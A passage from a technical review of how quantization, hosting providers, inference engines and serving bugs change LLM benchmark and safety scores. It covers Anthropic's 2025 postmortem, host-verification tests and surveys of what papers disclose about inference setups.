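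Earlier audits also give mixed results. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 1,067 questions. The QUIK method left Llama's share of safe answers at about 93% but cut Mistral's from 84.8% to 76.4%. AWQ lowered Llama's share more than Mistral's, by 3.6 points compared with 1.7. Fewer bits did not always mean fewer safe answers. A 2-bit Llama made with one method gave safe answers 89.0% of the time, compared with 84.4% for a 4-bit Llama made with another. These results fit Kaya's finding that the effect depends on the particular copy.

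*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that every quantization method tested made Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B less safe. At a high sampling temperature, the attack success rate for Llama rose from 29.8% before quantization to 42.4% with 4-bit AWQ, an increase of 12.6 points. Comparing the 42.4% with the unquantized model's 0.3% greatly exaggerates the effect, because the 0.3% comes from a different test.

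Their other three methods include further training on as few as ten examples. When the examples were harmless, Llama's attack success rate rose to between 17% and 42% at 4 bits, and the 8-bit figures were almost as high. Since 8-bit rounding errors are much smaller, the extra training probably caused most of the increase. With harmful examples, the rate rose as high as 85%. Chen and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that retraining during quantization can damage safety, but much weaker evidence that rounding can.

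Other studies found small or favourable effects. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, collected about 322,000 answers from nine models. Going from 16 bits to 4-bit AWQ left attack success the same or lower in seven of them. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, initially the weakest, where attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) reports that 8-bit copies stayed safe while 4-bit copies tended to lose some safety, with a drop of 10.5% for Llama 3. Safety rose by a similar amount in Kaya's smaller Llama.

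Some studies disagree because they measure something other than refusal. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, made a much harsher change by rounding both the weights and the model's intermediate results to 4 bits. Llama 3.1 8B's score on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, fell from 62.6% to 37.5% with plain rounding and to 57.5% with the best existing method. Plain rounding had also severely damaged the model's ability to predict text.

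SafetyBench scores also predict refusals poorly. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a version of Llama from which researchers had removed the tendency to refuse. Human reviewers rated 58.7% of its answers safe, compared with 90.6% for the original, but both versions scored 73.9% on SafetyBench.

Quantization methods behave more alike on ordinary text. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods and found an average correlation of 0.82 between their errors on web text. A passage that one method handles badly is usually hard for the others too. The correlation measures only how much worse the predictions become. Whether a model refuses a borderline request depends on which answer the errors favour, and two methods can worsen predictions equally while favouring opposite answers.

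Kaya advises using 8-bit copies where memory allows, because none of them shifted significantly after correction for multiple tests. The evidence doesn't rule out small shifts. For Llama in the free start, the confidence interval runs from −3.8 to +1.0 points, and an 8-bit GGUF copy of the same model complied 2.8 points less often than its 16-bit version. For 4-bit copies, Kaya recommends testing each file against its own original.

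## What incidents and provider comparisons show about deployed models

In August and early September 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, got noticeably worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three faults in the software and servers around the models. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chip (NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium) and tries to keep answer quality the same on all of them.

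The first fault was in routing. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers configured for inputs of up to a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the servers, sent many more to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so asking again often didn't help. On Amazon's Bedrock service, the misrouted share never exceeded 0.18%.

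The second fault began on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured the TPU servers. They occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

### A compiler flag and a missing token

The third fault came from the way TPUs choose the next token, and its history goes back to 2024.

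1. Claude's models calculate the probability of each possible next token in BF16. The software then keeps only the most probable tokens, typically those that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the total, and draws one of them at random.
2. The TPU's vector processor works natively in FP32. XLA, the compiler that produces the TPU's instructions, can save time by running some operations in 32 bits instead of 16. The flag xla_allow_excess_precision permits this, and it is on by default.
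3. Two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token could therefore run at different precisions and disagree. Sometimes the top token dropped out of consideration entirely.
4. In December 2024, engineers noticed this at temperature 0 and added a workaround.
5. In late August 2025, they deployed new sampling code that fixed the precision problem, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed.
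6. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in "approximate top-k", a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. The method is supposed to make mistakes only among improbable tokens. At certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations, it returned completely wrong results.

Here is an example of how step 3 can happen, using invented numbers. Between 0.25 and 0.5, BF16 values are about 0.002 apart, so a probability of 0.4010 is stored as 0.4004. Suppose one operation finds the highest probability in 32 bits and gets 0.4010, and another keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least 0.4010. The top token is then dropped, because its 16-bit probability is 0.4004.

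The flag is a build flag, like -O3, but it affected which words a deployed model could output as well as how fast it output them. It caused the December 2024 fault. The repair exposed the approximate top-k bug, which caused the bad answers in August 2025.

That bug was hard to pin down because its effects changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it on Claude Haiku 3.5 and found user reports consistent with it on Opus 3. Engineers couldn't reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway. They then switched to an exact top-k method and moved some more operations to 32-bit precision, which slightly reduced efficiency.

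### Why the tests missed it

Before releasing a change to all users, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, and tries the change on a small group. These checks did not detect the degradation. The company says that it relied too much on noisy evaluations, and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

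Another reason is probably that only some requests were misrouted, which diluted the effect on the overall score. If the wrong servers cut the pass rate on some test from 80% to 60%, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the overall rate by 0.16 points, and misrouting 16% would lower it by 3.2. The standard error on 500 prompts is about 1.8 points, so a single test would probably have missed the drop even in the worst hour. To detect it at all, the test prompts would also have had to go through the same routing as users' requests.

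A fault that affects few requests also has little effect on an overall safety score. If the wrong servers had refused 90% of harmful requests instead of 99%, misrouting 0.8% of requests would have lowered the overall refusal rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. The postmortem gives no refusal rates for the affected servers, so it is unclear whether the faults changed how Claude handled harmful requests.

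Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters and began work on tools to investigate user reports without weakening privacy.

### Later incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex, its programming agent, in October 2025. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team ran its evaluations separately on each type of hardware, which avoids the dilution problem. Some older machines did slightly worse, and the team removed them. They also found a bug in constrained sampling, which limits the model to tokens that fit a required format. In fewer than 0.25% of sessions, the bug made the model switch languages mid-answer. The team found no single large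 fault to explain a steady decline.

In 2026, Claude Code got worse again, although the layers below it worked properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three changes in the product itself. In March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Later that month, a feature meant to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, began clearing it on every turn. In April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's text) telling the model to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

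The company had tested the new line for several weeks without seeing any decline. It later removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. A safety test sent directly to the API, the interface programs use to access the model, would have missed all three changes because they affected only the products built on the API.

### One model at many hosts

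When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can host it, and each chooses its own chips, engine and settings. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, compares hosts by sending them 4,000 requests that may require a tool call, a structured command to another program such as a search engine. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports two measures. "Valid calls" is the share of a host's calls that follow the required format. "Similarity" measures whether the host's copy makes calls on the same requests as Moonshot's own service:

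similarity = 2 × requests where both make a call / (host's calls + Moonshot's calls)

The table shows some of the results for Kimi K2 0905 in November 2025.

| Where the model ran | Calls made | Valid calls | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 1,274 | 100% | – |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | 80% or more |
| vLLM, run by the testers | 1,325 | 76.0% | 80% or more |
| SGLang, run by the testers | 1,269 | 73.1% | 80% or more |
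| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | 80% or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

Moonshot also compared several runs of its own service with each other and got an average similarity of 84%, so a host at 80% is close to ordinary variation. Nebius's copy is far outside that variation. It made only about half as many calls as Moonshot's service, so its similarity could not have exceeded 67% even if every call had matched.

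Four hosts had between 72% and 73% valid calls, close to the figures for the two open-source engines. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that Moonshot's service has a component, the Enforcer, that stops the model from calling tools the current request doesn't offer, and that vLLM had no equivalent. The four hosts probably lacked one too, which may explain their similar scores. Moonshot's 100% is therefore a result of both the weights and the Enforcer.

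An engineer's first attempt to run the model on vLLM had gone much worse, with only 218 valid calls out of more than 1,200 possible. Most of the failures disappeared when the engineer built the full prompt separately and sent it directly to the engine, bypassing vLLM's handling of the template. vLLM had been leaving out the marker that prompts the model to begin its answer. Two smaller faults remained, one in how vLLM passed on empty messages and one in the code that read the model's calls. After Moonshot corrected its templates, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000.

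Scores for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b have also differed widely between hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes tests by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis on competition mathematics problems. The median score over 32 runs was 93.3% at most hosts, 80.0% at Microsoft Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested reasoning effort and always used medium. Its score rose to 93.3% within a week of an upgrade.

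Artificial Analysis (2026) now compares hosts with its own reference deployment of the official weights on tool calling, hard science questions and recall from long documents. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calling, against 37% for the reference. Among hosts of GLM-5.2, the strictest output limits cut the science score to half the reference score or less. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

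According to Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, the 15 hosts of that model range from 78% of the reference score (Google Vertex) to 104% (Amazon Bedrock), and ten score within 5% of the reference. In the updated mathematics results of August 2025, Amazon had the lowest score and Together AI had one of the highest, but Together AI is now second from the bottom, at 81%. The two comparisons used different tests, but an old comparison is a poor guide to a host's current quality.

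Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* concludes that the choice of host causes more variation in scores than any other factor in a model evaluation, especially for open-weight models. Epoch, a research organisation, ran several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond at different hosts. Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty or cut-off answers, or allowed shorter answers than they advertised. They also served newer models noticeably worse than established ones. Epoch counted a request that still failed after three retries as a wrong answer, so the score gaps between hosts partly reflect reliability.

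These failures would lower a mathematics score, but they could make a model look safer. If a host returns nothing for 10% of jailbreak prompts, and a judge counts each empty reply as a failed attack, an attack success rate of 20% would fall to 18%.

### Safety comparisons between hosts

There is very little evidence about refusals at different hosts. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduces a newer verifier, released with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. It lists six checks, which cover decoding settings, images, mathematics, tool calls and programming. None of them covers safety, and neither do Artificial Analysis's three tests of hosts. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis announced a Safety Index that covers refusals, but it describes the index as a measure of models, not hosts.

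A refusal measured through an API may not come from the model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes sending each harmful prompt ten times to several commercial models. Some services rejected requests, including most of the biological ones, before the model generated anything, and a request blocked on one attempt could pass on the next. *RefusalBench* (2026), a comparison of different companies' models on biology prompts, attributes Anthropic's high refusal rate to the whole route to the model, not to the weights alone.

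If a filter blocks a share f of harmful requests, and the model refuses a share r of the rest, the measured refusal rate is

f + (1 − f) × r

If f = 60% and r = 50%, the rate is 80%. On a second host running the same weights without a filter, the rate would be 50%. A tester who can't distinguish blocked requests from refusals might conclude that the second host had damaged the model.

### Testing whether a host runs the stated model

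Users of an open-weight model can check a host against their own copy of the weights. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, do this by making the host's random choices predictable. Engines such as vLLM sample by adding a random number to every token's logit and picking the highest total. A tester who knows the seed can generate the same random numbers, run the host's text through a trusted copy, and see which token the copy would have picked at each step. The score for one token is

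(z_c + T × g_c) − (z_h + T × g_h)

where c is the copy's choice, h is the host's, z is a logit, g is the random number and T is the temperature. If the choices agree, the score is zero. Honest setups agree on over 98% of tokens, and where rounding makes them differ, the gap is usually small.

The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. AUC measures how well the scores separate faulty setups from honest ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The calculation includes only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms.

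| Fault | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored attention data in 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The temperature error goes undetected here because the honest setups ran on two types of GPU and so already differ from one another. When the tester used the same GPU type, GPU count and engine as the host, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the error.

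Deciding which runs count as honest can be difficult. Karvonen and colleagues also ran Qwen3-30B-A3B at full precision with transformers and compared it with their vLLM reference. The average gap, excluding tokens that the sampling filters ruled out, was 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 for a 4-bit copy on vLLM. They left the transformers runs out of the honest group and argue that users have to decide which differences they will accept.

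Karvonen and colleagues checked five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. They tested at temperature 0, where the tester doesn't need the sampling seed. Groq and Silicon Flow behaved roughly as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence. A dishonest host could defeat this check by running the proper model only for requests at temperature 0.

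Other tests compare samples of text and need no seed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy. This is the sum of the average similarity of texts within each of two samples, minus twice the average similarity between the samples. If both samples come from the same model, the distance should be close to zero. Shuffling the texts between the samples many times shows how large a distance chance would produce.

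This test can miss real differences and flag harmless ones. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured its power, the probability of detecting a real change. For smaller models under quantization, power stayed below 0.2 and was often near 0.05, no better than the false-alarm rate they had set. They also found large distances between copies of the same model, even when one came from a reputable host, and attributed these to differences between inference engines. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead rank each of the host's answers among answers from a local copy, typically 100 per prompt. If the models match, every rank should be equally common. Karvonen and colleagues note that this rank test can't reliably detect 8-bit copies.

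Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start from the fact that honest hosts choose different temperatures, penalties and system prompts. Their test scores how surprising each answer is to a trusted copy of the model:

z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

Here s_t is the surprise at token t (minus the logarithm of its probability), and H_t and σ_t² are the mean and variance of the surprise under the copy's probabilities at that position. The test first finds the temperature at which the answers' scores center on zero, which absorbs shifts that affect every answer. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest setups normally produce.

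On 26 ordinary hosts of two models, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. Catching a host that secretly answered 10% of requests with a similar, cheaper model was harder. With 200 requests, the test's power ranged from 0.33 to 1.00 for the main substitutes, depending on the model and answer length. When Mei and colleagues calibrated the two older tests to tolerate the same range of honest setups, those tests had no power in the short-answer trials. The range has to be wide because, when it excluded repetition and presence penalties, the newer test raised false alarms in 26.9% of short-answer audits of the developer's own service.

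The test also accepts setups with 4-bit weights, so it can't be expected to catch every 4-bit copy. Hosts that used a 4-bit format nearly always passed on short answers. Kaya's 4-bit Llama complied with jailbreak prompts about 10 percentage points less often than the original, so a host could pass this test and still refuse at a quite different rate. A host can also fail because of a harmless change in settings.

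### When several parts change at once

Two hosts may differ in chips, engine, precision, template and filters all at once, so a tester can't tell from a gap between their scores which difference caused it, no matter how many prompts they add.

The best explanations of these incidents came from people who could change one part and test again. The engineer working on Kimi bypassed the template handling, and Anthropic removed lines from its system prompt one by one. Mytkowicz and colleagues used the same causal analysis when they fixed the position of the stack. The evidence about Azure is weaker because, although its score rose after the upgrade as expected, a newer version of vLLM brings other changes too.

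Outsiders can't change a host's stack, but they can build their own and alter one part at a time until its answers resemble the host's. Karvonen and colleagues did a simple version of this when they compared each host with local copies at known precisions. A resemblance suggests what the host changed but doesn't prove it, because an old template and coarser rounding can both raise the same divergence score. Matching scores don't prove that two stacks behave alike either, because differences can cancel out. If rounding makes a model comply with more harmful requests and a filter blocks about as many, the host's attack success rate will be about the same as the original's.

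## Surveys of what papers and safety reports disclose

Readers of a published score usually have only the researchers' description of their setup, whereas a host's customers can at least send more requests and compare the answers. Two surveys, one of computer systems papers and one of machine-learning papers, measured how much information those descriptions contain.

### The 2009 survey of systems papers

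Mytkowicz and colleagues looked at all 133 papers from four selective conferences (ASPLOS 2008, PACT 2007, PLDI 2007 and CGO 2007). Of these, they examined the 88 with at least one section on experimental method and evaluation. Where a paper was unclear, they gave its authors the benefit of the doubt.

None of the 88 papers mentioned link order or environment size. Eighty-three reported tests on more than one program or input, which could in principle average out the bias. Mytkowicz and colleagues considered this only a partial remedy, because averaging over their own 12 programs had not removed the bias. Thirty-six papers, some of them among the 83, relied on simulators, but link order had changed results on a simulator too. Mytkowicz and colleagues concluded that none of the papers with experimental results dealt adequately with measurement bias.

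The survey doesn't show how many of the papers' conclusions were wrong. Finding out would require repeating the experiments in other setups. The 2009 paper cites a similar comparison from medicine, in which Ioannidis checked 49 highly cited articles against later research. Later studies contradicted 16% of the articles and found that another 16% had made overly strong claims.

### The survey of machine-learning papers

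Pape and colleagues asked a narrower question, which was whether a reader could find out what inference software the researchers had used. They collected more than 35,000 papers from 2023 to 2025 from five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, ACL and EMNLP) and processed them in four steps:

1. A program extracted the text of each paper and kept those containing at least one keyword, such as "LLM", "Transformer" or "Llama".
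2. A language model read each remaining paper in full and decided whether its authors had run an open-weight text model themselves. It had to write out its reasoning first and reject the paper if unsure. This left 9,018 papers.
3. The same model searched these papers for the name of an inference engine and for a link to the authors' code.
4. A script checked each GitHub repository for a file that lists the software needed to run the code, such as requirements.txt or a Dockerfile.

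| What the authors provided | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No code | 2,257 | 820 named the engine (36%) |
| A GitHub repository that was deleted, empty or had no code | 460 | 180 named the engine (39%) |
| Code on GitHub with a dependency file | 3,860 | – |
| Code on GitHub without a dependency file | 1,778 | – |
| Code or a project page elsewhere | 663 | Files not inspected |

Pape and colleagues report that about 63% of accessible GitHub repositories (3,860 of 6,098) have a dependency file. The total includes 460 repositories without any code, and excluding them raises the share to 68%.

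Their abstract describes the inference stack as "rarely reported", but they report how many papers name an engine only for the 2,717 without usable code. Of these, 1,000 (37%) named one. The other 1,717, or 19% of all 9,018 papers, had neither usable code nor a named engine, so readers have almost no way to tell which engine was used.

The evidence is harder to interpret for papers with code. Pape and colleagues say that nobody can reconstruct the stack behind the 1,778 repositories without a dependency file, but that is too strong. The paper may name the engine, and a line of code that imports vLLM also identifies it, though not the version. Even when a repository has a dependency file, the file may be of little help. The script accepted makefiles and build scripts, which need not mention an inference engine, and many dependency files don't fix version numbers.

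### Likely errors in the classification

To check the language model's decisions, the researchers classified 50 papers by hand at each of three stages. They agreed with the model on 88% of papers for relevance, 96% for links to code and 94% for engine names. These rates are imprecise because the samples are small. The true rate for relevance, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 95%.

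The model tended to miss papers that used little-known open models or mentioned their use only in an appendix, so 9,018 is probably too low. Its main error in identifying engines was counting low-level kernel libraries as engines, which makes the 36% too high. If all its errors were of this kind, the true share would be about 30%.

Under the model's instructions, papers that used an open-weight model through a hosting company also counted as running it locally, and the host counted as an engine. Some of the 820 papers may therefore name a company such as Together AI without the reader knowing which software it used.

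The 0% and 36% figures from the two surveys measure different things, so they do not show that disclosure has risen. Naming an engine is comparable to stating which link order was used. Dealing with the bias requires testing several engines or tracing a difference to its cause, and Pape and colleagues did not count the papers that did either.

### Three safety benchmarks from 2026

Neither survey separates safety papers from the rest. Three benchmark papers from 2026 differ widely in what they disclose, but three papers are too few to show what is usual.

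*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents cause harm while they work on software. It combined 11 models with five harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and standing instructions. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful prompts, both plainly worded and rewritten as jailbreaks. The third paper is Deniz and colleagues' study of over 120 models.

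| | Feng and colleagues | Maple and colleagues | Deniz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine for open models | vLLM 0.23.0 for three; others hosted | Not stated; hosted by Together AI | vLLM, no version |
| Precision | Not stated | 8-bit for one model; others not stated | Not stated |
| Hardware | A100 GPUs for self-hosted models | Not stated | H200 GPUs |
| Decoding settings | Listed by model and harness, with many defaults | Recorded but not printed | Temperature 0, limit of 2,048 tokens |
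| Route to closed models | OpenAI, DashScope and OpenRouter | None tested | OpenRouter |
| Dates of the runs | Not stated | Recorded but not printed | Day and month, for closed models |

Feng and colleagues and Deniz and colleagues also publish their code, which may contain some of the missing details.

*V³AST-Bench* reports its settings in detail, which helps readers judge its results. GPT-5.6-Sol caused verified harm on 63.6% of eligible tasks in the Codex harness and 56.5% in OpenCode, a gap of 7.1 points. According to the appendix, Codex requested low reasoning effort for this model, while OpenCode requested medium. For GPT-5.5, both harnesses requested medium effort, and the gap was only 3.9 points. Part of the larger gap may therefore come from the reasoning setting rather than other differences between the harnesses.

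Feng and colleagues also recorded every request and checked the settings against this log. The log shows the settings a harness sent, but a server can apply further defaults, so the log would not have revealed a hidden repetition penalty like Ollama's.

The missing details can also matter. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 GB at 16 bits and less at 8 bits, so either version would fit on one of the 80 GB cards that Feng and colleagues used. The precision therefore can't be inferred from the hardware. For the Claude models, the paper lists only OpenRouter, which passes requests on to other hosts. The host made a difference during Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, which affected a much smaller share of requests on Amazon's Bedrock than overall.

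The MLCommons team recorded its software versions, decoding settings, prompt templates and run dates, but the paper doesn't include them. The team withholds its attack prompts so that nobody can reuse them, and the judge's configuration so that developers can't tune their models to it. Neither reason applies to the temperature or the run dates. Rerunning the benchmark may also be impossible for some models. Two of the ten models originally selected dropped out because Together AI changed its catalogue shortly afterwards.

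Maple and colleagues report that their judge passed 16.4% of harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of harmless ones as harmful. At those error rates, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of the benchmark's answers as unsafe, but it flagged only 11.1% for plain prompts and 18.7% for jailbreaks. The error rates must therefore come from answers that were harder to judge than the benchmark's average, so readers can't use them to correct the scores.

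Deniz and colleagues list the exact identifier of each closed model. The model they call GPT-5 is gpt-5-mini, and the one they call Claude-4.5 is Claude Haiku 4.5, both smaller members of their families. So when they report that privacy fell by 21.7 points from GPT-4o to GPT-5, they are comparing a full-size model with a small version of its successor.

### Proposed reporting rules

In January 2026, Pape and colleagues counted 200 systems for running language models. Of these, 121 were programs that people run themselves, 51 were hosted services and 28 were routers. The proposed rules depend on how much of the stack the tester controls.

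| Where the model runs | What to report |
|---|---|
| Tester's own machine | Engine and version, exact model file and precision, hardware, decoding settings, handling of the prompt template, optimisation settings; if possible, a container or a dependency file with fixed versions |
| Hosted service | Provider, exact model identifier, date, all request settings, any revision number or fingerprint that the service returns |
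| Router | Router and version, routing policy, provider and model chosen for each request, whether retries or fallbacks were on |

A container is more useful than an engine's name because engines disappear. Of the 200 systems, 44 had seen no changes to their main code for six months. For hosted services and routers, Pape and colleagues recommend repeating important tests and describing the results as valid for a particular time. They also advise testers to choose the engine before seeing any scores.

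The next table matches these items to faults described in earlier sections.

| Fault | Item that could expose it | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama's extra start token | Template handling; engine and version | Ollama added it even when told to leave the prompt unchanged |
| Ollama's repetition penalty | Decoding settings | The list has to include values the tester never set |
| LMDeploy's arbitrary tie-breaking | Engine and version | The reader has to know how that version breaks ties |
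| Current date in Llama 3.2's template | Template handling | The rules require a date only for hosted services |
| A 4-bit copy that refuses differently | Exact model file and precision | "4-bit" is not enough, since two such files can behave differently |
| Answers cut off too early | Decoding settings | A host may enforce a lower limit than it advertises |
| Marker missing from Kimi K2's prompts in vLLM | Template handling | The tester has to inspect the finished prompt |
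| Reasoning effort ignored on Azure | Provider and date | The reported request settings would have looked correct |
| Anthropic's misrouted requests | Date | Useful only once Anthropic had disclosed the fault |
| Empty replies counted as failed attacks | Retries and fallbacks | Results for each prompt would show it more directly |

Honest reporting would not have revealed many of these faults, because testers can describe only the settings they know about. Someone using Ollama might have written "temperature 0, official template, prompt passed through unchanged" without knowing about the extra token or the penalty. Reporting the engine's version still helps, because readers can identify affected results once somebody discovers the fault. To expose changes sooner, Pape and colleagues ask providers to attach a fingerprint of the system to every response.

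The rules also don't explicitly require the batch size or the number of simultaneous requests, although batching can change whether a model refuses a request. They cover the model under test but not the judge, although switching judges has changed safety scores more than switching engines.

Beyond record-keeping, Pape and colleagues recommend that leaderboards, where feasible, run each model on both a reference implementation and a fast engine and publish the difference. This can add a lot of computing time. On their H100, Qwen3 30B produced about 12 tokens a second with transformers and 127 with vLLM, so the reference run would take about ten times as long. For DeepSeek 7B, vLLM was only about 1.5 times as fast.

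The result also depends on which two engines the leaderboard uses. DeepSeek 7B's scores with transformers and vLLM were 0.15 points apart on GSM8K and 4.6 points apart on LiveCodeBench. A leaderboard that ran only GSM8K on these two engines would have shown almost no sensitivity to the engine, although the same model did far worse with Ollama.
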